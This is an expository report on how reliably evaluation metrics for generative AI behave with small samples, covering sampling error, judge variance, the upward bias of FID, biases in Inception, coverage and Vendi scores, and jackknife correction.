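# Small-sample reliability of evaluation metrics for generative AI systems

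## Estimates, samples and two kinds of error

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or computer code. Researchers and developers compare them using evaluation metrics, such as the share of exam questions that a language model answers correctly, or the distance between a set of generated photographs and a set of real ones. Each score comes from a limited sample, so a second sample of the same size would give a somewhat different score. Some metrics are also too high or too low on average. The small-sample reliability of a metric is how closely a score from a few test cases or outputs matches the score that unlimited data would give.

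Most of the tools for studying small-sample reliability come from older fields, such as survey research and educational testing. AI researchers were late to adopt them. Miller (2024) complained in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the literature on evaluating language models had largely ignored what other scientists know about analysing experiments.

### Eighteen out of twenty

Suppose a developer gives a language model 20 test cases and the model passes 18, an observed pass rate of 90%. Each test case is an *item* and each attempt at an item is a *run*; here there is one run per item. But the developer wants to know what share the model would pass given an endless supply of items of the same kind. That unknown share is the *estimand*. A rule for guessing it from data is an *estimator*. The obvious rule, passes divided by items, is a *plug-in estimator* because it applies the metric's formula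 to the sample as if the sample were the whole distribution.

A score of 18 passes out of 20 is consistent with a wide range of long-run pass rates. A model with a long-run pass rate of 90% would score exactly 18 in 29% of such tests. One with a rate of 80% would do so in 14% of them, and one with a rate of 70% in about 3%.

An estimator's bias and variance describe how its estimates would behave if the test were repeated many times with 20 fresh items each time. Here $\theta$ is the estimand and $\hat\theta$ is the estimate. The *bias* is the average of $\hat\theta$ over the repetitions, minus $\theta$. The *variance* is the average squared distance between the estimates and their own average, and its square root is the *standard error*. For a pass rate from $n$ independent items, the standard error is $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/n}$. Because $\theta$ is unknown, analysts substitute the observed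 0.9, which gives 0.067, or about 7 percentage points.

An estimator's *mean squared error* equals its squared bias plus its variance, so a biased estimator can have a lower error than an unbiased one. Suppose the developer adds one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure before dividing, and so reports 19/22, or 86%. If the true rate is 80%, this method gives estimates that are 2.7 percentage points too low on average, but its mean squared error is 0.0074, compared with 0.0080 for the plain pass rate, because its estimates vary less. If the true rate is 90%, the plain pass rate has the lower error, 0.0045 compared with 0.0050. A small bias of known size is acceptable, but bias of unknown size that differs from one model to the next is damaging because it can reverse a ranking.

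A single number doesn't show this uncertainty, so careful reports add an interval. A 95% *confidence interval* comes from a procedure that should capture the estimand in 95% of repeated samples. *Coverage* is the share of samples in which it actually does, which can differ from 95%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured coverage by simulating evaluations with true pass rates they had set. With 100 items, the usual textbook 95% interval had an actual coverage of 92.5%.

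A *credible interval* starts from a prior, which is a distribution of plausible values for $\theta$ chosen before seeing any data. The analyst updates the prior using the results, and a 95% credible interval contains 95% of the updated probability. If the prior treats every pass rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, 18 passes in 20 give an interval from 70% to 97%. Bowyer and colleagues point out that people routinely read confidence intervals as credible intervals. "There is a 95% probability that the true rate lies in here" describes a credible interval, and that probability depends on the prior.

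### Averages and curved functions

Pass rates and mean ratings on a five-point scale are both averages of item scores. For a pass rate, each item scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Miller treats the items in a test as random draws from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population" of items. Under that assumption, the sample average is unbiased at any sample size, even 20, and the only problem is its variance. The standard error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many items. For a true pass rate of 90%, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points with 20 items, 3.4 with 80 and 0.7 with 2,000.

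Many metrics for image and audio generators do not work this way, because no single output is right or wrong. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (Howard, Qi and Silva, 2026) describes the aim of a generative model as a model distribution that approximates a target distribution, so the evaluator has to compare two distributions. In practice, the evaluator compares a set of generated outputs with a *reference set* of real ones. This report calls scores from this comparison, and scores for the variety within one set, *distributional metrics*.

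Comparing images pixel by pixel is of little use because two photographs of the same cat may share hardly any pixel values. Evaluators instead pass every image through a fixed neural network and keep the vector it produces, called the image's *embedding*. For images, they usually use Inception V3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. The best-known metric of this kind, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), fits one Gaussian distribution to the embeddings of real images and another to those of generated images, then computes the distance between the two Gaussians. The choice of network is part of the estimand because a different network would give a different score even with unlimited data.

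A distance is a curved function of sample averages, and curvature produces bias. In an invented example with one coordinate, the metric is the squared difference between the average of the generated embeddings and a fixed reference average. Suppose the generator is perfect, so the true distance is zero, and the embeddings have variance 1. With 50 generated images, the sample average falls slightly above or below the true one. These errors average to zero, but squaring makes them positive, so the expected score is 1/50, or 0.02. Summed over 1,000 such coordinates, the expected score is 20 with 50 images and 0.2 with 5,000.

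Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, give the general argument. Let $I$ be the true average and $\hat I = I + \xi$ the average over $N$ samples, and let the metric be a smooth function $G$. Then

$$G(\hat I) \approx G(I) + \xi\, G'(I) + \tfrac{1}{2}\xi^2\, G''(I).$$

Over repeated samples, $\xi$ averages to zero, so the middle term drops out. But $\xi^2$ averages to $C/N$, where $C$ is the variance of the quantity under the generator, which leaves a bias of roughly $C\,G''(I)/2N$. For a straight-line function, $G''$ is zero, so plain averages are unbiased. For the squared difference above, $G''$ is 2, and the formula gives the 1/50. Because $C$ depends on the generator, two generators with the same number of samples can have different biases. The bias shrinks faster than the standard error as the sample grows ($1/N$ against $1/\sqrt{N}$),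 but in high dimensions it starts large.

Some item-level metrics are curved functions rather than averages. An F-score, for example, combines a classifier's hits, misses and false alarms in one ratio. Some distributional metrics can be estimated without bias, as averages can. One is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a distance built from pairwise similarities, which *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) uses to compare image sets.

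### What can vary

"The score would have been different" can mean several things, depending on what one imagines changing.

| What varies | Example | Does a larger test set reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Another draw of 20 tasks happens to contain harder ones | Yes |
| Runs | The model passes an item once and fails it on the next attempt | Yes; so do more runs per item |
| Training seed | The same training recipe with other random numbers yields a slightly different model | No; one has to train several models |
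| Reference set | Another 10,000 real photographs have a slightly different average embedding | No, if only the generated set grows |
| Judge | One AI judge (a model that scores another model's outputs) is stricter than another | No; it takes more judges or a check against human labels |

Miller splits the variance of an average score into the two parts listed in the first two rows, one from the choice of items and the other from the randomness of the model's answers. Both parts shrink as the number of items grows. In his worked example, where item difficulty is spread evenly from never passed to always passed, the randomness of answers accounts for two thirds of the total variance. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared pairs of real models on the same items and also found that the noise from runs typically exceeds the noise from items. On MATH500, a set of mathematics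 problems, the standard error from items was usually less than half of that from runs.

Repeating an evaluation on the same items measures only the noise between runs. Wang gives an example in which model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, model B answers 52, and neither model's answers change between runs. B would lead by two in every rerun. But a new sample of 100 questions would typically change either score by about five, so the lead is no evidence that B is better in general.

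Whether the draw of items counts as error depends on the estimand. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on exactly these items, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider universe of similar ones. If the developer cares only about these 20 items, and the model always answers them the same way, then 90% is exact and needs no interval. According to NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, some pairs of language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Similarly, the training seed is a source of error for someone comparing two training methods but is irrelevant to someone choosing between two finished models.

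Of the sources of error, the choice of judge is the one that a larger test set reduces least. In the preprint *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), nine AI judges scored 42 systems (14 models with three prompt set-ups each) on a scale from 0 to 5. The judges differed in which systems they rated higher, not just in how strict they were. The error formula divides the variance from that disagreement only by the number of judges, so adding items does not reduce it. With a single judge and unlimited items, the smallest detectable difference between two systems would still have been 0.40 to 1.09 points, depending on the item set. These limits apply to one scoring method and one panel, which included a deliberately weak judge. When the judges instead chose the better of two answers, seeing each pair in both orders, the disagreement almost disappeared.

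Safety ratings show a related pattern. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark for harmful outputs, with three AI judges. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance and the wording of the judging prompt for less than half a percent. A variance estimate from three judges is rough, though leaving out any one of them did not change the overall finding. Messing also shows that the coverage of intervals that ignore the judge gets worse as items are added, because the interval narrows while the judge's offset stays the same.

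### Why test sets stay small

Writing more items would solve much of this problem, but evaluators don't, mostly because of the cost. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a set of 510 legal contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of 2 million US dollars. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, took more than 60 expert mathematicians to produce around 300 problems.

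Test items for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, are expensive to run as well as to write. Each of the 75 items in MLE-Bench, for example, is a whole machine-learning competition. Trials with people limit sample size even more. Testing whether a model helps novices carry out a laboratory procedure requires novices, a laboratory and supervision, and each participant supplies only about one observation.

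Large datasets can also contain very few items of a particular kind. Some of FrontierMath's 23 categories held fewer than three problems. Big Bench, a large collection of language tasks, splits into sub-tasks that Bowyer and colleagues would analyse separately, since results from different sub-tasks do not come from one distribution. If a test has only a dozen medical questions, or a dozen prompts in one language, it can give a precise overall pass rate but almost no information about performance on those items.

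### The wrong population

Everything so far concerns sampling error, the gap between a sample and the population it came from. A test can also sample from the wrong population. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a model's users write in English and half in Swahili, and that the model handles 90% of the English requests and 60% of the Swahili ones. The estimand is 75%. A test with 20,000 English items will give a 95% interval of about 89.6% to 90.4%, which is valid for English but centered 15 points above the estimand. No interval formula can correct this, because the formulas use the spread among the observed items and none of those items are in Swahili. Adding more English items would narrow the interval but leave it centered near 90%.

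Real cases are harder to spot because the population is rarely written down. Miller's super-population is an assumption. Benchmark authors write items or collect what they can find, rather than drawing them at random from a list of all possible items. How far a score applies to "similar" items is therefore a matter of judgement about the items, regardless of the interval's width.

An evaluation can use the wrong measure as well as sample the wrong population. NIST gives the example of a claim about mathematical reasoning that rests on accuracy at answering mathematics problems. Whether that accuracy reflects mathematical reasoning is a question of *construct validity*. AI judges raise the same difficulty, since three judges can agree closely and share a mistake, so Messing leaves the correctness of judges to outside evidence such as human labels. The language example has a straightforward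 fix, which is to collect Swahili items and weight the two pass rates by each group's share of users. The remaining error is then sampling error, most of it from the language with fewer items.

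## Why scores that compare distributions are biased in small samples

### Computing the Fréchet Inception Distance

FID reduces a set of images to averages, variances and covariances. Inception V3 gives each image an embedding of $d = 2{,}048$ numbers, and the evaluator computes the average vector and the covariance matrix of each set. A covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. With $\mu_r, \Sigma_r$ for the real images and $\mu_g, \Sigma_g$ for the generated ones, the score is

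$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_r) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_g) - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\left(\Sigma_r^{1/2}\,\Sigma_g\,\Sigma_r^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right).$$

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the power 1/2 means the matrix square root. Lower scores are better, and zero means that the averages and covariances match exactly.

With a single coordinate, the FID formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the real embeddings have average 1.0 and standard deviation 2, and the generated ones have average 1.5 and standard deviation 3. The first term is 0.25 and the second is $4 + 9 - 2\times 6 = 1$, so the FID is 1.25.

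If both sets of embeddings are exactly Gaussian, the FID equals the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average squared distance that points must move to turn one distribution into the other. Real embeddings are not Gaussian, so in practice the FID measures the distance between Gaussians fitted to the two sets. Using more images does not change the quantity the FID estimates, but it does reduce the error from computing $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ on a finite sample.

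### The 1/n bias

The Taylor argument for a single average carries over to many averages at once. FID depends on 2,048 averages and about 2.1 million variances and covariances, each of which the evaluator estimates from the same $n$ images. Let $a$ be the list of true values, $\hat a = a + \xi$ the list of estimates, and $G$ the formula. Then

$$G(\hat a) \approx G(a) + \sum_i \xi_i\, G_i + \tfrac12 \sum_{i,j} \xi_i \xi_j\, G_{ij},$$

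where $G_i$ and $G_{ij}$ are first and second derivatives at the true values. As with a single average, the middle term vanishes over repeated samples. The product $\xi_i\xi_j$ averages to $C_{ij}/n$, where $C_{ij}$ measures how the two underlying quantities vary together from image to image. The result is

$$E[G(\hat a)] = G(a) + \frac{K}{n} + \text{terms in } \frac{1}{n^2}, \qquad K = \tfrac12\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,G_{ij}.$$

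$K$ depends on both the spread of the generator's outputs ($C_{ij}$) and the curvature of the formula at the generator's true statistics ($G_{ij}$). It also has millions of terms, so a bias that is negligible for one average can dominate an FID.

FID is always biased upward. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected error for Gaussian embeddings as $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_g)/n$ plus a nonnegative remainder. A finite sample therefore makes every generator look worse on average than it is.

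### Two identical Gaussians

The size of the bias is easiest to see when the true distance is zero. Suppose the real and generated embeddings both follow a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, with mean zero, variance 1 in every coordinate and no correlations. The evaluator knows the real distribution exactly and has $n$ generated images.

As in the earlier squared-difference example, the error in each sample average adds $1/n$ to the expected score, or $d/n$ over all coordinates.

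If a coordinate's true variance is 1, its sample variance is $1+h$, where $h$ is the sampling error. When $h$ is small, the sample standard deviation is about $1 + h/2$, so its squared difference from 1 is about $h^2/4$. For $n$ Gaussian samples, $h^2$ averages $2/(n-1)$, so each coordinate adds an average of about $1/(2(n-1))$ to the score.

Finally, each pair of coordinates shows some covariance in the sample although its true covariance is zero. When Chen and colleagues expand the matrix square root, an accidental covariance $h$ adds $h^2/2$ to the score in this example. Here $h^2$ averages $1/(n-1)$, so each pair adds $1/(2(n-1))$, and there are $d(d-1)/2$ pairs. Altogether

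$$E[\widehat{\mathrm{FID}}] \approx \frac{d}{n} + \frac{d(d+1)}{4(n-1)}.$$

| Part of the expected score | $d=10$, $n=100$ | $d=2{,}048$, $n=50{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the averages | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Errors in the variances | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Accidental covariances | 0.23 | 20.96 |
| Total | 0.38 | 21.02 |

A perfect generator would score about 21 with 50,000 images. Nearly all of that comes from accidental covariances. There are 2.1 million of them, with a typical size of 0.0045, and they cannot cancel because the formula squares them. The total varies little between samples, with a standard error of about 0.02, because it sums millions of small positive terms.

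The approximation holds only when there are many more images than dimensions. With 100 images in 2,048 dimensions, the sample covariance matrix has zero variance in at least 1,949 directions, and each of those directions adds 1 to the score. If the evaluator also estimates the reference from $n$ real images, the expected score in the table roughly doubles, and generating more images removes only the half that comes from the generated sample.

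The figure of 21 does not carry over to real images, because their embeddings have a different scale. Multiplying every variance by 0.1 divides the bias by ten. The bias also depends on the relative sizes of the variances. If the generator is perfect and the variances along the main axes of the data are $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, each pair of axes contributes to the bias in proportion to $\lambda_i\lambda_j/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$. This is never more than the smaller of the two variances, so directions in which the images hardly vary add little.

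### How large the bias is

Chen and colleagues bound the error for any pair of Gaussians, provided that no variance exceeds 1, that the averages lie at most 1 apart and that the reference is known. The bias of the plug-in FID is at most of order $d^2/n$, and its variance is at most of order $d/n + d^2/n^2$. Some Gaussian pairs reach the bias bound, so its order cannot be lowered for all of them. To hold the error below a fixed amount, the number of images therefore has to grow with the square of the dimension, which is about 4.2 million for $d = 2{,}048$. The bounds omit constants, so 4.2 million is not a recommended sample size. They do show that the error in high dimensions is mostly bias, because the standard error is already small once $n$ is well above $d$.

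In a simulation from the same work, Chen and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in 5,000 dimensions from a Gaussian whose true distance to the reference was 5. Over 50 repetitions, the plug-in estimate averaged 37.9, with a standard deviation of 0.014. The leading term of the expansion predicts an excess of 32.7, close to the observed 32.9.

They also measured the bias on real embeddings, using seven image generators trained on ImageNet. Nobody knows the true FID of these generators, so they used a corrected estimate from 300,000 images per generator as the reference. The table gives the average error of the plain FID on Inception embeddings.

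| Generated images | Average error of the plug-in FID |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.59 |
| 20,000 | 1.72 |
| 30,000 | 1.11 |
| 40,000 | 0.80 |
| 50,000 | 0.63 |

Using five times as many images cut the error by a factor of 5.7, close to the factor of 5 that a $1/n$ bias implies. The predicted pattern appears even though such embeddings do not satisfy the theory's Gaussian assumption. Even with 300,000 images, the plain FID was about 0.12 above the corrected value. At 50,000 images, the average error was 6.9 with embeddings from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, and 0.23 with embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. These errors cannot be used to judge which network is better, because the two networks produce scores on different scales.

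An FID from 10,000 images is therefore not comparable to one from 50,000. For the generators in the table, changing the sample size alone moves the score by about 3 points. Chong and Forsyth noted in 2020 that some publications reported FID at 10,000 images and others at 50,000.

### When the bias reverses a ranking

Using the same number of images for every generator removes that problem but not the difference in $K$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that generator A has a true FID of 8 and generator B a true FID of 9, and that their expected scores with $N$ images are

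$$A = 8 + \frac{150{,}000}{N}, \qquad B = 9 + \frac{50{,}000}{N}.$$

| $N$ | A | B | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 23.0 | 14.0 | B |
| 50,000 | 11.0 | 10.0 | B |
| 100,000 | 9.5 | 9.5 | tie |
| 500,000 | 8.3 | 9.1 | A |

Generator A is better than generator B, but B scores better at every sample size below 100,000. Repeating the test with 50,000 new images would keep giving the same wrong order.

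Bias in FID can reverse a ranking. In 2018 Bińkowski and colleagues constructed a 2,048-dimensional example with exactly Gaussian distributions in which, according to Chen and colleagues, FIDs from 50,000 samples consistently ranked two distributions in the wrong order. Chong and Forsyth later trained two image generators of the same design, DCGAN, independently and plotted each one's FID against $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of images. The two lines crossed, so which generator looked better depended on $N$.

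A score can be stable across runs and still be biased. Chong and Forsyth computed the FID of five generators 50 times each, using 50,000 images every time, and the standard deviations were between 0.04 and 0.06. Chen and colleagues measured a bias about ten times as large at that sample size, though on other generators. A developer who reruns the evaluation and reports "±0.05" has therefore measured the variation between runs but not the bias, which is the larger error.

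Measurements on the seven ImageNet generators suggest that FIDs at a fixed $N$ can sometimes be compared, although Chong and Forsyth concluded that they never should be. At 50,000 images, the generators' bias averaged 0.63 with a standard deviation of only 0.03, so a gap of 0.2 between two of them would be much too large for unequal bias to explain. At 10,000 images the standard deviation was 0.13, and the same gap would be doubtful. Chong and Forsyth did find very different slopes across models, but most of those models produced different kinds of images, such as faces and ImageNet objects, which nobody would rank against each other. Unequal bias is most likely to mislead when the gap or the sample is small, and when the generators differ in how varied their outputs are, since that variation enters $K$ directly.

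### The Inception Score

The Inception Score is an older measure that needs no reference images. Inception V3 assigns each generated image $x$ a probability for every ImageNet class, $p(y\mid x)$. A good generator should make images that the classifier recognises with confidence, and it should make many kinds of them. Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$, is low for a confident prediction and high for an even spread over classes. The score combines the two aims:

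$$\log \mathrm{IS} = H\big(\text{average of } p(y\mid x)\text{ over images}\big) - \text{average of } H\big(p(y\mid x)\big).$$

Higher scores are better. The second term is a plain average, so it has no bias. The first term is the entropy of an average, and because entropy is concave, the plug-in estimate is too low on average.

The extreme case is a sample of one image. The average of $p(y\mid x)$ is then the same as the single $p(y\mid x)$, so the two terms cancel and the score is exactly 1, however varied the generator is. Larger samples have the same problem to a lesser degree, because some classes turn up too often by chance and others too rarely, which makes the sample look less evenly spread across classes than the generator's output is.

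For two classes Chong and Forsyth derive a bias in the log score of about

$$-\frac{C}{2N\,P(1-P)},$$

where $P$ is the average probability of the first class over all images the generator could make and $C$ is the variance of that probability from image to image. If the classifier is certain about every image, $C$ equals $P(1-P)$ and the bias is $-1/(2N)$. If it gives 50% to each class for every image, $C$ is zero and so is the bias. The penalty is thus larger for the generator with recognisable images.

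The effect is easy to notice with 1,000 classes. An ideal generator that produces all 1,000 equally often and always recognisably has a true score of 1,000. Its expected score is about 900 with 5,000 images, the number Chong and Forsyth give as common practice, and about 990 with 50,000. For BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, they found that the score rose as $N$ grew, as the theory predicts. Strictly, the argument applies to the logarithm of the score. Exponentiating raises the average again, but only by about half the variance of the log score, which is 0.03% for BigGAN at 5,000 images.

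### Precision, recall, density and coverage

A single distance cannot distinguish a generator that makes poor images from one that makes good images with too little variety. Several pairs of scores are designed to measure quality and variety separately, and most use nearest neighbours. The evaluator draws a ball around each real image in embedding space, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest real neighbour, where $k$ is commonly 3 or 5. For recall, the evaluator draws balls around the generated images instead, using the same method.

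| Score | Definition | Expected value for a perfect generator |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of generated images that lie in at least one real image's ball | Below 100%, by an amount that depends on the data |
| Recall | Share of real images that lie in at least one generated image's ball | Below 100%, by an amount that depends on the data |
| Density | Number of real balls that contain a generated image, divided by $k$ and averaged over the generated images | 1 |
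| Coverage | Share of real images whose ball contains at least one generated image | About $1 - 2^{-k}$ with equally many real and generated images |

The balls represent regions where images of that kind exist. In $d$ dimensions, their radius shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/d}$ as the sample size $n$ grows. Ten times as many images reduce the radius by 68% in two dimensions, but by only 3.5% in 64 dimensions. In high dimensions, the estimated region therefore stays coarse at any practical sample size.

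Coverage has an exact expected value when the generator is perfect. Take one real image and sort all the others, real and generated, by distance from it. Its ball contains no generated image only if the $k$ nearest images are all real. A perfect generator's images are interchangeable with real ones, so with $N$ real and $M$ generated images

$$E[\text{coverage}] = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{N-i}{N+M-i}.$$

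If a generator matches the real distribution exactly, its expected coverage is 97% with $k=5$ and two large sets of equal size. With 10,000 real images and only 1,000 generated ones, the same generator's expected coverage is 38%. A coverage figure therefore means little without both set sizes and $k$.

Density has no bias in this case. Each real ball contains on average a share $k/N$ of the distribution, and so $kM/N$ generated images. Summing over the $N$ balls and dividing by $kM$ gives an expected density of 1 at any sample size. However, good images can offset bad ones. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) gives an example with three generated images and $k=2$. Two central images lie in three balls each and score 3/2 each, while a bad image scores 0, so the average is a perfect 1.

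Density also helps explain why precision is too low for a perfect generator. A generated image lies in $k$ real balls on average, but the balls overlap unevenly. In high dimensions, some images lie in many balls and others in none, and each image outside all the balls lowers precision. The same happens to recall, with real and generated images swapped.

For imperfect generators the error can go either way. Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, tested several estimators on artificial data whose true values they could compute. They looked at a whole curve instead of a single pair of scores. If $p$ is the density of the real distribution and $q$ that of the generated one, each weight $\lambda$ gives a point with

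$$\text{precision}_\lambda = \int \min(\lambda p,\, q), \qquad \text{recall}_\lambda = \text{precision}_\lambda / \lambda.$$

One of their tests used four clusters of points, which held 20%, 20%, 60% and 0% of the real data and 0%, 50%, 10% and 40% of the generated data. If we ignore the clusters' thin tails, a very large $\lambda$ gives a precision of 60%, the share of generated data in clusters that also occur in the real data. A very small $\lambda$ gives a recall of 80%. At $\lambda = 1$ both are 30%, because the clusters that the two distributions share have very different weights in each. The nearest-neighbour precision in the table above is meant to estimate only the 60% figure.

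In this test, the estimator based on the usual precision and recall was too high, and it largely missed the difference in weights. Points in sparse regions have distant neighbours, so their balls are huge and cover space that holds hardly any real data. In another test, with two 64-dimensional Gaussians with different means, the same estimator was too low. Both tests used 10,000 points per distribution, but Sykes and colleagues set $k$ to 100 in the first and 4 in the second. In the first, they also drew the balls on one half of the data and counted on the other half. The estimator can therefore err in either direction, but these tests don't isolate what determines the direction.

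The Gaussian test also reveals a problem with the estimand. A Gaussian density is positive everywhere, so real data can occur anywhere in the space. With unlimited data, precision at very large $\lambda$ is therefore 100% for any two such Gaussians, however far apart they are. A finite sample gives a lower and more sensible number only because it contains few points from the tails. Any score below 100% is formally biased, but removing that bias would make the score useless. Sykes and colleagues recommend reporting the curve, or a summary that does not depend on the curve's end points.

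Sykes and colleagues also argue for a larger $k$. Their estimator classifies each point by counting how many of its $k$ nearest neighbours are real and how many are generated. If the true share of real points is one half, the estimated share has a standard error of 25 percentage points with $k=4$, however much data is collected, and 5 points with $k=100$. They prove that their estimator approaches the true curve on average if $k$ grows without limit while $k/n$ goes to zero, and if one half of the data is used to build the classifier and the other half to test it. In their experiments they use $k=\sqrt n$. The split matters because precision at each $\lambda$ equals the lowest weighted sum of error rates that any classifier of real and generated points can reach. Testing a classifier on the same points that were used to build it underestimates its error rates, so the estimated precision and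 recall come out too low. Using a classifier that is worse than the best possible one pushes them up. Sykes and colleagues suspect that some encouraging results in the literature come from these two errors offsetting each other.

For a related estimator and smooth distributions without heavy tails, Sykes and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks as $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $d$ is the dimension. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples in two dimensions and $2^{66}$ times as many, or about $7\times10^{19}$, in 64 dimensions. This is an upper bound, and they have not shown that every method must be as slow. Here too, the observed spread does not reveal the bias. In their simulations, the methods differed in bias but had very similar variation from sample to sample, and that variation was already small at 10,000 points.

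### Calibrated versions

Where one can calculate the score of a perfect generator, one can also rescale the metric. Salvy and colleagues do this for coverage. In their Clipped Coverage a real image no longer counts as covered as soon as one generated image falls in its ball. It earns $j/k$ for $j$ generated images, up to a maximum of 1. For a perfect generator the expected average is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{M} \min\!\left(\frac{j}{k},1\right)\binom{M}{j}\frac{\mathrm{B}(k+j,\;M-j+N-k)}{\mathrm{B}(k,\;N-k)},$$

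where B is the beta function and the factors after the minimum give the probability that a ball contains exactly $j$ generated images. With $k=5$ and two large sets of equal size the sum is 0.75, so the raw score of a perfect generator falls far short of 1.

Salvy and colleagues then calculate the expected raw score when some of the generated images are junk that lies outside every ball, which amounts to using the formula with a smaller $M$. If half the images are junk, the expected raw score is 0.47. Their calibration uses a lookup table that converts 0.75 to 1 and 0.47 to 0.5, and treats the junk shares in between the same way. A calibrated score of 0.8 means that the generator covers the data as well as a set with 80% good images and 20% junk would. Ordinary coverage is still 87% when half the images are junk, so it doesn't reflect most of the damage.

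They propose Clipped Density to measure the quality of individual images. It caps each generated image's score at 1, which lowers the example above from 1 to 2/3, and it shrinks unusually large balls to the median radius. There is no formula for its ideal value, so the evaluator scores the real images against each other, leaving each one out of its own count, and divides the generated images' score by the result. The final score is also capped at 1, which brings back a small downward bias, because a perfect generator sometimes scores below 1 by chance but can never score above 1 to offset it.

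The paper that introduced these scores tested them on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with 25,000 images as the real set and another 25,000 as the "generated" set in most tests. Clipped Density was the only fidelity score that behaved as intended in all four fidelity tests, which included a growing share of junk images and matching outliers in both sets. Independent tests would be stronger evidence, and these tests do not show how the scores behave with a few hundred images. The calibration also assumes that bad images are far from all real data. If a generator's images are all slightly wrong instead, a score of 0.8 means only that it scores the same as a set in which 20% of the images are bad in that way.

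### Diversity scores with a ceiling

The Vendi score measures the variety within one set of outputs, without a reference set. The evaluator chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical outputs and 0 for completely different ones, and fills an $n \times n$ matrix with the similarities of all pairs. Dividing the matrix by $n$ gives eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ that are non-negative and add up to 1. The score is

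$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\!\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right).$$

The score can be read as an effective number of distinct outputs. If all $n$ outputs are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the score is 1. If they are all completely different, every eigenvalue is $1/n$ and the score is $n$.

The score cannot exceed $n$, so a sample of 100 outputs cannot show that a generator can produce 1,000 different things. Below this ceiling, the score is also biased downward, as the Inception Score is, because its exponent is an entropy and plug-in estimates of entropy are too low on average. For example, a generator that chooses evenly among 1,000 outputs with nothing in common has a true score of 1,000, but its expected score is about 94 with 100 outputs, 560 with 1,000 and 950 with 10,000.

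The ceiling on the Vendi score mainly hides differences between generators, whereas the bias in FID can reverse a ranking. For example, if one hypothetical generator chooses evenly among 500 unrelated outputs and another among 5,000, their expected scores with 100 outputs each are about 88 and 99, a gap of 12% for a tenfold difference in variety. A Vendi score close to the number of outputs therefore gives only a rough lower limit on the generator's variety, and the evaluator needs more outputs to learn how far the variety exceeds that limit.

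## Removing bias with the jackknife and by extrapolation

Most of the bias in FID and in entropy-based scores such as the Inception Score comes from a term of the form $K/n$, where $n$ is the sample size and $K$ is an unknown constant that depends on the generator. Because this term shrinks predictably as the sample grows, an evaluator can estimate it by comparing the scores of a larger and a smaller sample, and then subtract it.

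### Leaving out one observation at a time

In 1949, the British statistician Maurice Quenouille used this idea to correct estimates of serial correlation, which measures how closely successive values in a time series resemble each other. He computed the estimate on the whole series and on each half, then doubled the whole-series estimate and subtracted the average of the two half-series estimates. Halving a sample doubles a bias of $a_1/n$, so the doubled estimate and the average both have a bias of $2a_1/n$, which cancels in the subtraction. In 1956 he extended the method to smaller groups, down to single observations. John Tukey later named it the *jackknife*.

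Let $\hat\theta$ be the plug-in estimate from all $n$ observations, and $\hat\theta_{(-i)}$ the same estimate with observation $i$ left out. The jackknife estimate is

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{JK}} = n\,\hat\theta - (n-1)\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \hat\theta_{(-i)}.$$

If the plug-in estimate has the expected value $\theta + a_1/n + a_2/n^2$, each leave-one-out estimate has the same expected value with $n-1$ in place of $n$. The expected value of the jackknife estimate is therefore

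$$n\theta + a_1 + \frac{a_2}{n} - (n-1)\theta - a_1 - \frac{a_2}{n-1} = \theta - \frac{a_2}{n(n-1)}.$$

The $1/n$ term has gone, whatever the value of $a_1$. The remaining bias is of order $1/n^2$.

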